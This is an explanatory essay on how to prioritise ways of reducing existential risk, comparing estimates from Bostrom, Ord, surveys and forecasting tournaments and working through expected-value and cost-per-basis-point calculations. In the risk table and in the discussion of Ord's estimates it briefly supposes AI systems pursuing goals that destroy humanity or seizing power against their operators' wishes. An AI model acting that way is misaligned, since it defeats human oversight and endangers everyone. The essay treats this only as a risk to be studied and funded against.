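# How to prioritise among ways of reducing existential risk: AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology, brain-computer interfaces and human enhancement

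## The risks, and the technologies proposed to reduce them

Existential risk is the chance of an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys most of what humanity could become. Well-known possible causes include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). A small academic field has studied such events since the early 2000s, and philanthropists have funded it heavily. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) added up the grants that one funder, Open Philanthropy, had made by December 2021: $196 million for potential risks from AI (not all of it about existential risk), $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks. Whether that was a good split depends on how large each risk is and how much each grant would lower it, both of which are hard to know.

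An option here is a line of work that someone could fund or join to reduce existential risk. Some options address a risk directly. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or humanity intend, and biodefence tries to prevent, detect or limit pandemics. Other options are indirect. Supporters of human enhancement hope that people with better minds would solve problems that today's researchers cannot. Some people have the same hope for brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from neurons, write signals to them, or both. Atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed form of nanotechnology in which machines would build products by placing individual molecules, has raised about as much hope as alarm.

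### What makes a risk existential

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classifies risks by how many people they affect and how severely. For example, the theft of a car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons is not an existential risk, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

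In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) refined the wording and distinguished four kinds of existential catastrophe. Humanity might go extinct. It might survive but stagnate permanently, never reaching what he calls technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. It might reach maturity in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it without such flaws but later ruin its prospects. Extinction is easy to recognise, but recognising the other three requires a view about which futures are worth having, a point critics of the field often raise.

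Bostrom argues that even a tiny reduction in existential risk has great expected value. He starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because extinction also prevents all later human history. Most people judge the opposite. Bostrom estimates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, it has room for about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth a hundred million lives in expectation (10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸). Cutting it by a basis point, which is one hundredth of a percentage point, would be worth ten thousand times more. Including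 space settlement and digital minds raises these totals by many orders of magnitude.

The calculation relies on premises that many people reject. It adds lives together, and it counts a life that might begin in a million years the same as one already in progress. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* article on *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book, describes a rival view called the procreation asymmetry, which holds that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is not in itself good. On that view, a long future could even count against survival. But much of the case for small reductions in risk does not depend on the far future. With some eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of near-term extinction by one basis point would save about 800,000 of their lives in expectation. That is far fewer than Bostrom's number, but enough for any health ministry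 to take seriously.

### One technology, two roles

In 2002 Bostrom treated the same technologies as threats and as remedies. He tentatively ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the ways intelligent life on Earth might suddenly end, badly programmed superintelligence fourth and a genetically engineered pathogen fifth. Yet he also recommended developing superintelligence early, because it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous interval between the first self-replicating nanomachines and the defences against them. He saw a strong initial case for intelligence augmentation too. His general advice was to slow dangerous technologies and hasten protective ones, a policy now known as differential technology development. The order of arrival matters on this account because having superintelligence first would reduce the danger from nanotechnology, while having nanotechnology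 first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

| Technology | As a source of existential risk | As a means of reducing another risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Systems more capable than humans pursue goals that end in humanity's destruction, or people misuse such systems | Advice on policy; faster work on defences against other technologies |
| Biotechnology | Engineered pathogens, released in an attack or by accident | Vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors, diagnostics |
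| Nanotechnology | Self-replicating machines that destroy the biosphere; an unstable arms race | Medical defences against pathogens; defences against hostile nanomachines |
| Brain-computer interfaces | A regime gains the means to monitor or steer minds, and so never loses power | Better human thinking, and through it better work on alignment or biodefence |
| Human enhancement | A biological caste system, existential only if it became permanent | More people able to solve hard problems, alignment among them |

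The evidence behind the rows is uneven. The risk from brain-computer interfaces is an extrapolation from Bostrom's passing remark that "mind-control technologies" might help make a bad world government stable against revolt. Cremer and Kemp worry that upgrading the human body could lead to a caste system, but they do not claim that it would last forever.

Often the same experiment can be both a source of risk and a means of protection. Bostrom cites Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice and instead made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated animal it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. They published the result openly. Some protective work does not create this kind of risk. Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* (2024) gives two examples. One is metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect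 an unknown pathogen. The other is cleaner indoor air, through filtration and germicidal light. Both help against natural and engineered diseases, and research on them systematically favours defence.

How much credit an option deserves also depends on its counterfactual, meaning what would happen without it. If a woman drives a friend to the airport, but he would otherwise have taken a train that arrived in good time, her lift makes no difference to whether he catches his flight. Similarly, a grant makes no difference to whether a project is funded if another funder was ready to pay for it.

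Marginal value is the difference made by the next unit of money or work, rather than the average across everything spent. A household's first smoke alarm may well save a life, but a sixth in the same two rooms adds almost nothing, even though the average benefit of the six is still substantial. The next dollar is therefore not necessarily best spent on the largest risk. But the size of a risk limits how much any option can reduce it, which is why so many people have tried to estimate it.

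### Estimates from 2008 to 2022

In July 2008, an informal survey asked participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford for their best guesses at the chance that each of eight kinds of disaster would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone, before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) published the medians in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* and told readers to take them "with a grain of salt". The medians exclude blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so they may be too high. The respondents were also self-selected, since they had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes.

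Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* are one person's judgement after long study. They cover the hundred years to 2120 and count unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction. The right-hand column below comes from Aird (2020), a public database of such estimates in which the researcher Michael Aird entered most of Ord's.

| Risk | 2008 survey: extinction by 2100 (median) | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
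|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | about 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 2% | about 3% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.05% | about 0.01% |
| Nanotechnology | 5% (weapons); 0.5% (accident) | no separate figure; part of a group at about 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | about 0.1% |
| Climate change | not asked | about 0.1% |
| All risks together | 19% | about 17% (one in six) |

The two totals are similar, but the estimates that make them up differ. Ord's nuclear figure is a tenth of the 2008 median even though he counts more outcomes over a longer period. His total also includes a risk of about one in 30 from human-made dangers that nobody has yet foreseen. Neither list includes a separate estimate for human enhancement or brain-computer interfaces.

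Ord wrote that each of his numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), Aird teases him for giving a remarkably narrow margin for this topic. Aird also notes that Ord's largest figure, for "unaligned AI", is ambiguous. It might cover only systems that seize power against their operators' wishes, or it might also include systems that faithfully serve a malicious operator. If Ord meant only the first, total risk from AI on his view could be well above 10%.

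The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to try to get better estimates than a questionnaire or a single author could provide. The 169 participants were either experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, describes four stages of deliberation, with incentives for participants to forecast accurately and to persuade one another. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

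A sixfold gap in extinction forecasts remained after months of argument among people rewarded for changing each other's minds. The medians also don't show how far apart individuals were. According to a reader's comment on a later survey, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the middle 90% of tournament forecasts for extinction caused by AI ranged from at most about one in a million to 37%.

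The two groups' track records so far don't show which to believe either. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute scored both groups on 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and they did about equally well. Skill at three-year questions may not carry over to questions about 2100 anyway.

These exercises are easy to compare incorrectly. *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, compares the tournament's figures with a 16% chance of extinction that it attributes to Ord. Ord's one in six is the chance of existential catastrophe, which includes collapse and dystopia, and it covers a period twenty years longer. Some unknown part of the apparent gap between Ord and the forecasters therefore comes from the different definitions.

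### What has moved since

In 2024 Ord reassessed his four main risks. He judged that climate risk had fallen, because the highest emissions path had become implausible and climate scientists had narrowed their estimate of the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would probably cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, and the withdrawal of the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction. Pandemic risk had changed in both directions. Developers had cut the record time for producing a vaccine from ten years to one, but governments were spending disappointingly little on preparing for the next outbreak, and laboratories were still making pathogens more dangerous as part of their research.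 On AI, he found some technical developments reassuring but thought the race between companies was getting worse.

He separates two reasons an estimate of risk can fall. Lower emissions reduced the climate danger itself, while better knowledge of how the climate responds to carbon showed that the danger had always been smaller than estimated. A funder who treats every drop in an estimate as an achievement will overpay for work that only corrects the estimate.

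The surveys of 2026 concentrate on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which now runs a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, reports in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Impact is broader than harm, but the panel's next round covered harm directly. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on answers collected in May and June, both groups put the chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 above one half. This agreement is notable because superforecasters were the less worried group in 2022. However, a forecaster can consistently expect a major harm event and think extinction very unlikely.

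The highest recent estimates come from a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk who were due to attend a Summit on Existential Security. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Readers who commented on the survey pointed out that people who doubt the premise are unlikely to attend such a summit. The question also differs from the tournament's, because "permanent disempowerment" includes futures in which everyone survives. The difference between 6% in 2022 and 25% in 2026 therefore doesn't show how far opinion moved.

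### How little the nanotechnology figures rest on

There are many estimates of the risk from AI, but Aird's database has only four for nanotechnology. Two are the medians from the 2008 questionnaire, 5% for weapons and 0.5% for an accident. *12 Risks with infinite impact* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015) gives the third, a 0.01% chance that nanotechnology will end all human life, or cause civilisation to collapse without recovery, within a hundred years. The last is Ord's 2%, which covers a group of risks that also includes dystopian regimes, hostile aliens, microbes brought back from other planets and radical scientific experiments, so no separate figure for nanotechnology can be extracted from it.

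The remaining estimates come from a conference questionnaire and one report, and they differ by a factor of five hundred if the larger figure is used. The questionnaire's age also matters. In 2008 its participants thought nanotechnology weapons more likely than superintelligent AI to kill at least a million people before 2100, by 25% to 10%, and rated the two equal as causes of extinction. Opinion was roughly similar when Bostrom put nanotechnology at the top of his list. The field's attention has since moved to AI, and people still use the old numbers though nobody has tested them. A prioritiser can reasonably use a range from 0.01% to a few per cent for nanotechnology, provided that nobody treats its midpoint as a finding.

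Engineered pandemics have more estimates, and these vary even more widely. Ord's estimate is 3%, while Aird lists one of 0.0001% for synthetic biology from Pamlin and Armstrong. One person's estimates can also vary. Pamlin and Armstrong's report gave AI a range of 0 to 10%, but a year earlier Stuart Armstrong, who wrote its chapter on the individual risks, had said in an interview that humanity's chance of not surviving AI was between a third and a half. He added that his number fluctuated a lot. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose entry in Aird's list is 10%, called his estimate "kind of a random number".

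### The doubts about AI, and about the whole exercise

Sceptics of extinction by AI begin with the lack of an established mechanism. Asteroids have left craters, and pathogens have killed on a large scale before. The AI system in the usual scenario has never existed, so the argument for extinction depends on a series of guesses: that someone builds it, that its goals go wrong, that its intelligence gives it the power to act on them, and that nobody stops it in time. Cremer and Kemp think this lack of evidence perversely raises AI's ranking among risks, because an author can tell a seemingly complete story about a future machine killing everyone that no one can yet rule out, whereas data limit the stories an author can tell about climate change. Ord himself called the case for AI risk the most speculative case for a major risk in his book.

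Ord's 2024 review gives some technical reasons to doubt the classic scenario, which involved agents trained by trial and error to win, with no knowledge of human values. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing and are not inherently agents, and he thought they might level off near the human abilities shown in that writing. He also expected that people would manage to build powerful agents out of them. Developers have since done so, which makes this the weakest of the sceptics' points today.

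In a critique of *The Precipice* recorded in Aird's database, James Fodor estimated the existential risk from unaligned AI over a century at 0.05%, one two-hundredth of Ord's figure. Fodor considered only one route to disaster and warned readers not to take his estimates very seriously. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disputed some of the inputs and arrived at a substantially higher figure. The reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* observes that how sceptical to be about unprecedented events is an open question, and that strong scepticism could lower Ord's estimate of total existential risk from one in six to one in 1,000.

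Bostrom's 2013 paper gives the best available answer to the demand for a mechanism. He argues that a risk is not negligible merely because it is hard to quantify, just as a cave is unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. He adds that the analysis behind an estimate may be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is fatally flawed, in which case the disaster would have a 1% chance. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the original estimate. Very low estimates of AI risk are therefore hard to defend unless the sceptic is extraordinarily sure of the reasoning behind them. The argument does not support estimates as high as 10% or 25%, however, because these may also be flawed, and allowing for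 that would usually lower them.

Cremer and Kemp's larger criticism is that every estimate in this field depends on moral assumptions about what counts as an existential catastrophe. Judging whether humanity has lost its "potential" requires a view of what that potential was, and the most influential authors tend to picture a technologically mature civilisation spreading through space. On Bostrom's definition, a billion years of sustainable and equal life on Earth without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, a view few people alive would share. The estimates also rest on empirical assumptions, above all that technology cannot be stopped, so that the only choice is which inventions come first. Cremer and Kemp see no good argument that adjusting the relative speed of technologies around the world is easier than banning some of them, and they doubt that anyone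 can tell decades ahead which unbuilt technology will be safer. The estimates come from a small group of scholars, mostly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, with disproportionate funding from very rich donors. Aird also warns that many estimators had seen each other's figures and talked at length. Ten similar answers may therefore amount to two or three independent ones.

Part of this criticism can be answered. The tournament included superforecasters chosen for their record, and they gave lower estimates than the experts, which is some evidence that the choice of estimators had been pushing the numbers up. The estimators were still not representative of humanity. Aird defends explicit figures because readers can see where they disagree with them, and regrets that people in the field had made so many strategic decisions without first collecting and criticising a wide range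 of estimates. Funders who refuse to name a probability still imply one by how they allocate their budgets. Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always be partly subjective, and ask that analysts state their assumptions and study extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth having.

That separation is the most useful part of the critique for choosing between options. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction by plague or machine would be terrible, and an option that makes it less likely has value on almost any moral view, with exceptions such as the procreation asymmetry. An option whose main benefit is to avert stagnation or a flawed future needs a further argument about what would make the future good. Much of the case against a permanent caste of enhanced people, or a regime that controls minds, depends on such an argument.

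## Calculating how much an option is expected to reduce risk

Nobody can run a randomised trial of ways to prevent extinction, because there is only one world to test them in. The researcher NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, describes a more modest method. It is to trace the steps by which an option would lower the risk, estimate the chance of success at each step, and then estimate how large the effect would be if every step succeeded. A simple version needs five numbers:

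expected reduction in risk = s × t × c × e − h

- s is the chance that the money makes the work succeed where it would otherwise fail.
- t is the chance that it succeeds in time.
- c is the chance that the outcome still depends on it.
- e is the fall in existential risk if all this holds, in percentage points.
- h is the expected risk that the option adds.

Because s accounts for what would have happened anyway, it is the difference between two probabilities. If a vaccine project has a 60% chance of success with a grant and a 50% chance without it, s is 10%. Joint projects are harder to assess. Suppose two funders each give half the money, and the project would fail if either withdrew. Each can truthfully claim the whole of s, but adding their claims together counts the same success twice. Game theorists divide the credit with a formula called the Shapley value, which requires knowing what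 each combination of contributors would have achieved. Nobody knows that here, so NunoSempere suggests a rough substitute: lowering the estimate in proportion to the number of people whose help the project needs.

Even work that succeeds may make no difference. A new antiviral drug might arrive a year after the pandemic, which is too late, and t accounts for this. The drug might also arrive in time but not be needed because cleaner indoor air has already stopped the pathogen from spreading, and c accounts for this.

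Harm (h) is subtracted at the end because a project can do damage whether or not it succeeds. Like the rest of the formula, h is an expected value, so an option with a 10% chance of adding 20 basis points of risk has an h of 2 basis points.

Each factor after s has to be estimated assuming that the earlier ones hold. For example, t is the chance that the work finishes in time if it succeeds. This is often higher than the chance someone would give at the outset, because work that succeeds was probably easier than its funders feared, and easier work takes less time.

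The same care matters for e. Suppose there is a 50% chance that other measures will make pandemics harmless, and that otherwise pandemics carry a 2% existential risk. The average risk is then 1%. A drug that removed all the remaining risk would have a c of 0.5 and an e of 2 percentage points, so it would lower risk by 1 point, which is correct. A funder who used the average risk as e would get 0.5 × 1, or half a point, which is too low because the average already accounts for the chance that the other measures work.

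Splitting a forecast into steps can also lower the final estimate. Five steps at 50% each multiply to about 3%, and people seldom give any step a probability of 95%, even when that would be accurate. A useful check is to multiply s, t and c and ask whether the result is a believable chance that the grant makes any difference.

### Three ways to spend $100 million

Suppose a funder has $100 million to spend on human enhancement, AI safety research or biodefence. The table uses invented numbers to show how the calculation works.

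| | Human enhancement | AI safety research | Biodefence |
|---|---|---|---|
| s: the money makes it succeed | 5% | 2% | 30% |
| t: in time | 30% | 90% | 80% |
| c: the outcome still depends on it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| e: fall in risk | 10 points | 6 points | 0.3 points |
| s × t × c × e | 7.5 basis points | 5.4 basis points | 3.6 basis points |
| h: added risk | 2 basis points | 0.5 basis points | 0 |
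| Expected reduction | 5.5 basis points | 4.9 basis points | 3.6 basis points |

For enhancement, the grant has a 0.75% chance of making a difference (0.05 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0075). Multiplying this by 10 percentage points gives 0.075 percentage points, or 7.5 basis points. Subtracting 2 basis points for harm leaves 5.5.

Biodefence ranks last because it removes so little risk when it works, even though it is six times as likely to succeed as enhancement and fifteen times as likely as AI safety research. The overall chance of making a difference is 12% for biodefence, 0.9% for AI safety research and 0.75% for enhancement. A funder who picks the top option should therefore be more than 99% sure that the money will prevent nothing. Chances this small are also the hardest to estimate.

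Enhancement's lead over AI safety research is only 0.6 basis points, and it depends on the estimate of harm. If h were 3 basis points instead of 2, enhancement would drop to 4.5 and AI safety research would come first.

People disagree about whether work in real fields does more harm than good. NunoSempere is not sure that the AI safety community has done more good than harm, since people in circles close to it helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and its warnings may have alerted less scrupulous people to how powerful AI would be. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson similarly worry that lobbying the wrong policymakers, or lobbying the right ones badly, could make governments take existential risk less seriously. They conclude that strategy research should take priority for now, partly because it is further from implementation and leaves more chances to correct mistakes. Their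 own organisation does strategy research, but the argument is sound wherever a mistake would be hard to reverse.

The example also assumes a fairly high risk from AI. An e of 10 points makes sense to someone who accepts Ord's estimate of one in six for all existential risk. A funder who accepts the median superforecaster's 2022 estimate of 1% for extinction might cut e to 1 point for both enhancement and AI safety research. With everything else unchanged, AI safety research would be expected to reduce risk by 0.4 basis points and biodefence still by 3.6, while enhancement would be expected to increase risk by 1.25.

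### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many philanthropists and career advisers use a different calculation, the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. The funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, created it, according to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on careers, then developed a quantitative version with staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* sets out the three factors as ratios:

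- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three ratios cancels the percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources, leaving the good done per extra dollar.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a problem poses one percentage point of existential risk, that the world spends $50 million a year on it, and that doubling this spending would solve 5% of it. Solving 1% of the problem would reduce existential risk by 1 basis point. Each 1% increase in resources solves 0.05% of the problem, and an extra $1 million increases resources by 2%. Multiplying these gives 1 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 basis points per million dollars, or $10 million per basis point.

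The units cancel regardless of how spending actually relates to progress. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* observes that this makes the framework true by definition, but that the framework alone doesn't show what future work would achieve. We still have to estimate how much of the problem the next dollar would solve.

80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, so users can add scores instead of multiplying. It is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems differ by four points (a factor of 100), and treats a gap of three or less as closer to a tie. The scores can make one problem look 10,000 times better than another, but 80,000 Hours does not believe differences that large because a very high score may be a mistake. In the worked example, the best option is about one and a half times as good as the worst,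 so all three are tied by this standard.

The two calculations overlap. Importance roughly corresponds to e, and tractability to s and t. Neglectedness affects both s and c, since in a crowded field someone else is more likely to fund the same project or solve the same problem. But the framework has no separate terms for harm or a deadline, so anyone who uses it for existential risk has to include both in the estimate of tractability, where they are easy to forget.

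The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, arrived at nearly the same three factors without setting out to. He considered research problems whose solution arrives all at once. A companion article, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, gives each problem a threshold D. Once total resources reach D, researchers have solved the problem completely, but they do not know in advance how large D is. For a sole funder, Cotton-Barratt puts the value of an extra dollar of research today at

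kB ÷ z

where B is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, z is everything spent on the problem so far, and k is a constant. B corresponds to importance, 1/z to neglectedness and k to tractability.

He also shows how to estimate k. Suppose there is a probability p of success by the time total spending has grown from z to a much larger sum y, and that each doubling along the way is equally likely to bring the solution. Then k is p divided by the natural logarithm of y/z. Because of the logarithm, large disagreements about difficulty have only a modest effect on k. If an optimist thinks there is an even chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times today's total, and a pessimist thinks that will take 10,000 times, their values of k differ only by a factor of two. Exceptions include a perpetual motion machine, for which p is almost zero, and travel to other stars,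 which is so far off that the next doubling has almost no chance of achieving it.

*Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* applies a simplified version to nuclear fusion, dividing by annual spending instead of total spending. It assumes that the world spends $5 billion a year, that fusion would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so an extra dollar is worth (0.5 × 1,000) ÷ (5 × 4.6), or about $22.

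In this model, extra money brings forward a solution that may well have come anyway. If fusion arrives in 2060 instead of 2050, the world loses ten years of its benefits and keeps the rest. But a solution to an existential risk has no benefits if it arrives after the catastrophe. The fusion formula can still give a first estimate if B stands for the risk that a solution would remove each year, but a funder then has to ask separately whether there is a deadline.

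### Problems with no partial solution

Solving a tenth of the malaria problem has a clear meaning, because each bed net protects somebody. Partial progress is harder to define for AI alignment, since a superintelligent system that is nine-tenths aligned might be as dangerous as one that is not aligned at all. 80,000 Hours handles such cases with expected value, counting a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction. This works well when each extra dollar raises the chance of success a little, but it can mislead badly when a solution has a known minimum cost.

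A 2017 comment on *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* gives the example of a drug that costs $1 billion to create. If the field has $1 million, doubling its funds buys 0.1% of the drug, so the problem looks close to intractable. If the field has $100 million, doubling its funds buys 10%, so the problem looks a hundred times more tractable, though the drug is no easier to make. As the comment suggests, neglectedness offsets this difference. It is a hundred times lower in the second case, so under the framework each extra million dollars buys 0.1% of the drug in both cases.

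But paying for 0.1% of a drug's development cures nobody unless others pay for the rest. The first $999 million has no effect until someone adds the last $1 million, which then appears to produce the whole benefit. A funder should therefore ask whether others will provide the rest, and neglect is a reason to doubt that they will. The answer determines s in the formula above. A lone grant of $1 million towards the drug has an s of about zero, but the same grant could have an s close to 1 if it completes a budget that would otherwise fall short.

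The difficulty is smaller when the cost is unknown. If D might be anywhere between $2 million and $10 billion, every extra dollar has some chance of reaching it, and the expected return is smooth again. This is why Cotton-Barratt's model can handle problems with no partial solution. But it doesn't help a funder whose budget is far below any plausible value of D.

*Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives this factor too much weight. 80,000 Hours replies in effect that returns usually diminish because people take the best opportunities first, though it accepts that they might increase at very small scales. It also accepts that neglect is a good sign only when others have neglected a problem for bad reasons. This defence is fair for a large field with many separate projects. For a single project, the budget is better evidence of its returns than the size of the field. A funder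 who can estimate the effect of a grant directly does not need the framework, which 80,000 Hours designed for cases such as political advocacy and original research, where direct estimates are extremely hard.

### The price of a basis point

Dividing the grant by the expected reduction in risk gives the cost per basis point. In the worked example, spending $100 million on enhancement is expected to reduce risk by 5.5 basis points, which is about $18 million per basis point. The equivalent cost is about $20 million for AI safety research and $28 million for biodefence.

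Published figures range from under $2 million to hundreds of billions of dollars, largely because some measure what a reduction is worth and others measure what it costs. NunoSempere thinks that confusing the two has led people to overvalue many projects, and compares the mistake to overpaying for headphones. A good pair might be worth at least $6,000 to someone who uses them all day, but nobody should pay that when excellent ones cost less than $500.

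The highest valuations count only people now alive. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from a willingness to pay $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is $1,000 per person for each basis point of risk, or about $340 billion per basis point for the population of the United States. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI is justified even if future generations are given no value.

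| Source of the figure | Dollars per basis point | How it was reached |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, applied to the United States | about $340 billion | What residents would pay to avoid the risk of death |
| Open Philanthropy, as quoted by NunoSempere | $20 billion | $200 trillion for saving the world; a bar for beating global development charities |
| Forum answer by Khorton | $3.5 billion | Cost of saving as many living people through charity |
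| NunoSempere, upper limit | about $3 billion | Tens of millions of people working for decades to remove all risk |
| Forum answer by Linch | $100 million to $1 billion | Gut feeling about the grants available |
| NunoSempere, AI safety research | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | Cost of the whole field divided by its effect |
| NunoSempere, lower limit | about $5.4 million | All the money available divided by all the risk |

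A government deciding how much to spend in total needs the valuations at the top of the table, while a funder choosing between options needs the costs, which are much less certain.

The estimate for AI safety research assumes that the field has so far reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, that it employs 300 to 10,000 people at $70,000 to $150,000 a year each, and that they have worked in it for three to seven years on average. The upper end of the estimate is about 700 times the lower end. SoGive, which commissioned the work some years before its publication, suspected that the effect might be larger, and the field smaller, than the estimate assumes, which would make reducing risk cheaper.

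The price of further work may also be higher than this estimate, which is an average and not a marginal value. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* points out that 500 researchers would probably have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would have.

Other estimates measure the effect of one researcher. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* expresses risk in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, so 100 microdooms make a basis point. In one of its models, one additional career averts 49 microdooms, about half a basis point. If such a career cost $5 million, a figure chosen here for illustration, averting one basis point would cost about $10 million. The post calls its models "extremely naive and simple", and they assume that existential risk from AI is above 20%.

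*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives a low estimate of 830 years of life saved per researcher in expectation, and a median estimate of 5 million years, about 6,000 times as many. A factor of six of this difference comes from different assumptions about how much future life is at stake, and a factor of four from the number of researchers. The remaining factor of 250 comes from the chance that the research works (s) and the reduction in risk if it does (e), the two factors with the least data.

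Estimates can also contain simple arithmetic errors. NunoSempere quotes an illustrative calculation by the research organisation Rethink Priorities in which $8 billion to $20 billion reduces existential risk by 0.6%, and gives the cost as $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. If the 0.6% means 0.6 percentage points, it is 60 basis points, and the cost is $133 million to $333 million per basis point. If it means 0.6% of the existing risk, the cost per basis point is even higher.

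With errors this large, cost per basis point is more useful for rejecting options than for ranking them. By NunoSempere's limits, a funder can drop an option early if it costs more than about $3 billion per basis point, because such an option could not remove the risk even if much of humanity worked on it. An option that plausibly costs less than $5.4 million per basis point deserves enthusiastic support, though this limit would rise if more money became available or the total risk fell. Most real proposals, like the three in the example, fall between these limits.

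### Choosing a cause and choosing an option

Deciding whether AI or biotechnology should have priority does not determine which grant to make, because an average for each cause hides differences between its projects. In the worked example, AI safety research is expected to reduce risk by 4.9 basis points and the biodefence grant by 3.6. For a weaker AI safety project, with a 1% chance of success instead of 2%, the figure would be only 2.2, and the biodefence grant would be the better choice.

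The ranking of causes also depends on how broadly each one is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. Malaria, for instance, looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of it. Similarly, a supporter of biodefence could make it look better by comparing "germicidal light in hospitals" with the whole of AI safety, and a supporter of AI safety could compare one narrow part of that field with the whole of biodefence. Comparing specific grants of the same size prevents much of this.

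Moral views matter more when choosing between causes than when choosing within one. Rozendal and colleagues note that research on priorities between causes overlaps with research on values, while research on priorities within a cause overlaps with strategy. A funder choosing between work on malaria and work on pandemics that might end humanity has to decide how much future people count, but a funder choosing between two biodefence grants usually doesn't. Options that all reduce existential risk fall in between. They can be compared by how much they reduce that risk, but people who disagree about which futures would be catastrophes will measure the reduction differently.

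Some options don't belong to a single cause. Enhanced researchers might work on alignment, vaccines or something nobody has yet thought of, so a funder who picks AI as the top cause and then compares only AI safety projects would never consider enhancement. Choosing a cause first does save time, and it makes sense for a student who must specialise before knowing which jobs will exist. Even then, the choice of cause may matter less than how good the student is at the work. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median one, a far larger gap than any between the three options in the example.

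## When the chance of success is very small

In the worked example, the funder's top choice has an estimated 0.75% chance of making any difference. That estimate is probably too high, because the funder chose the option for its high estimate. Better statistics can partly correct this. But even if 0.75% were correct, the funder would still have to decide whether it is reasonable to give up a fairly safe benefit for a slim chance of a huge one. More data can't settle that, because it is a question of decision theory.

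### Why the top estimate is usually too high

Suppose three grants would each reduce existential risk by 4 basis points. The funder doesn't know this and estimates each reduction with an error that has a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 2 basis points. Although the errors are as likely to be negative as positive, the funder picks the grant with the highest estimate, which will be 5.7 basis points on average because it has the most favourable error.

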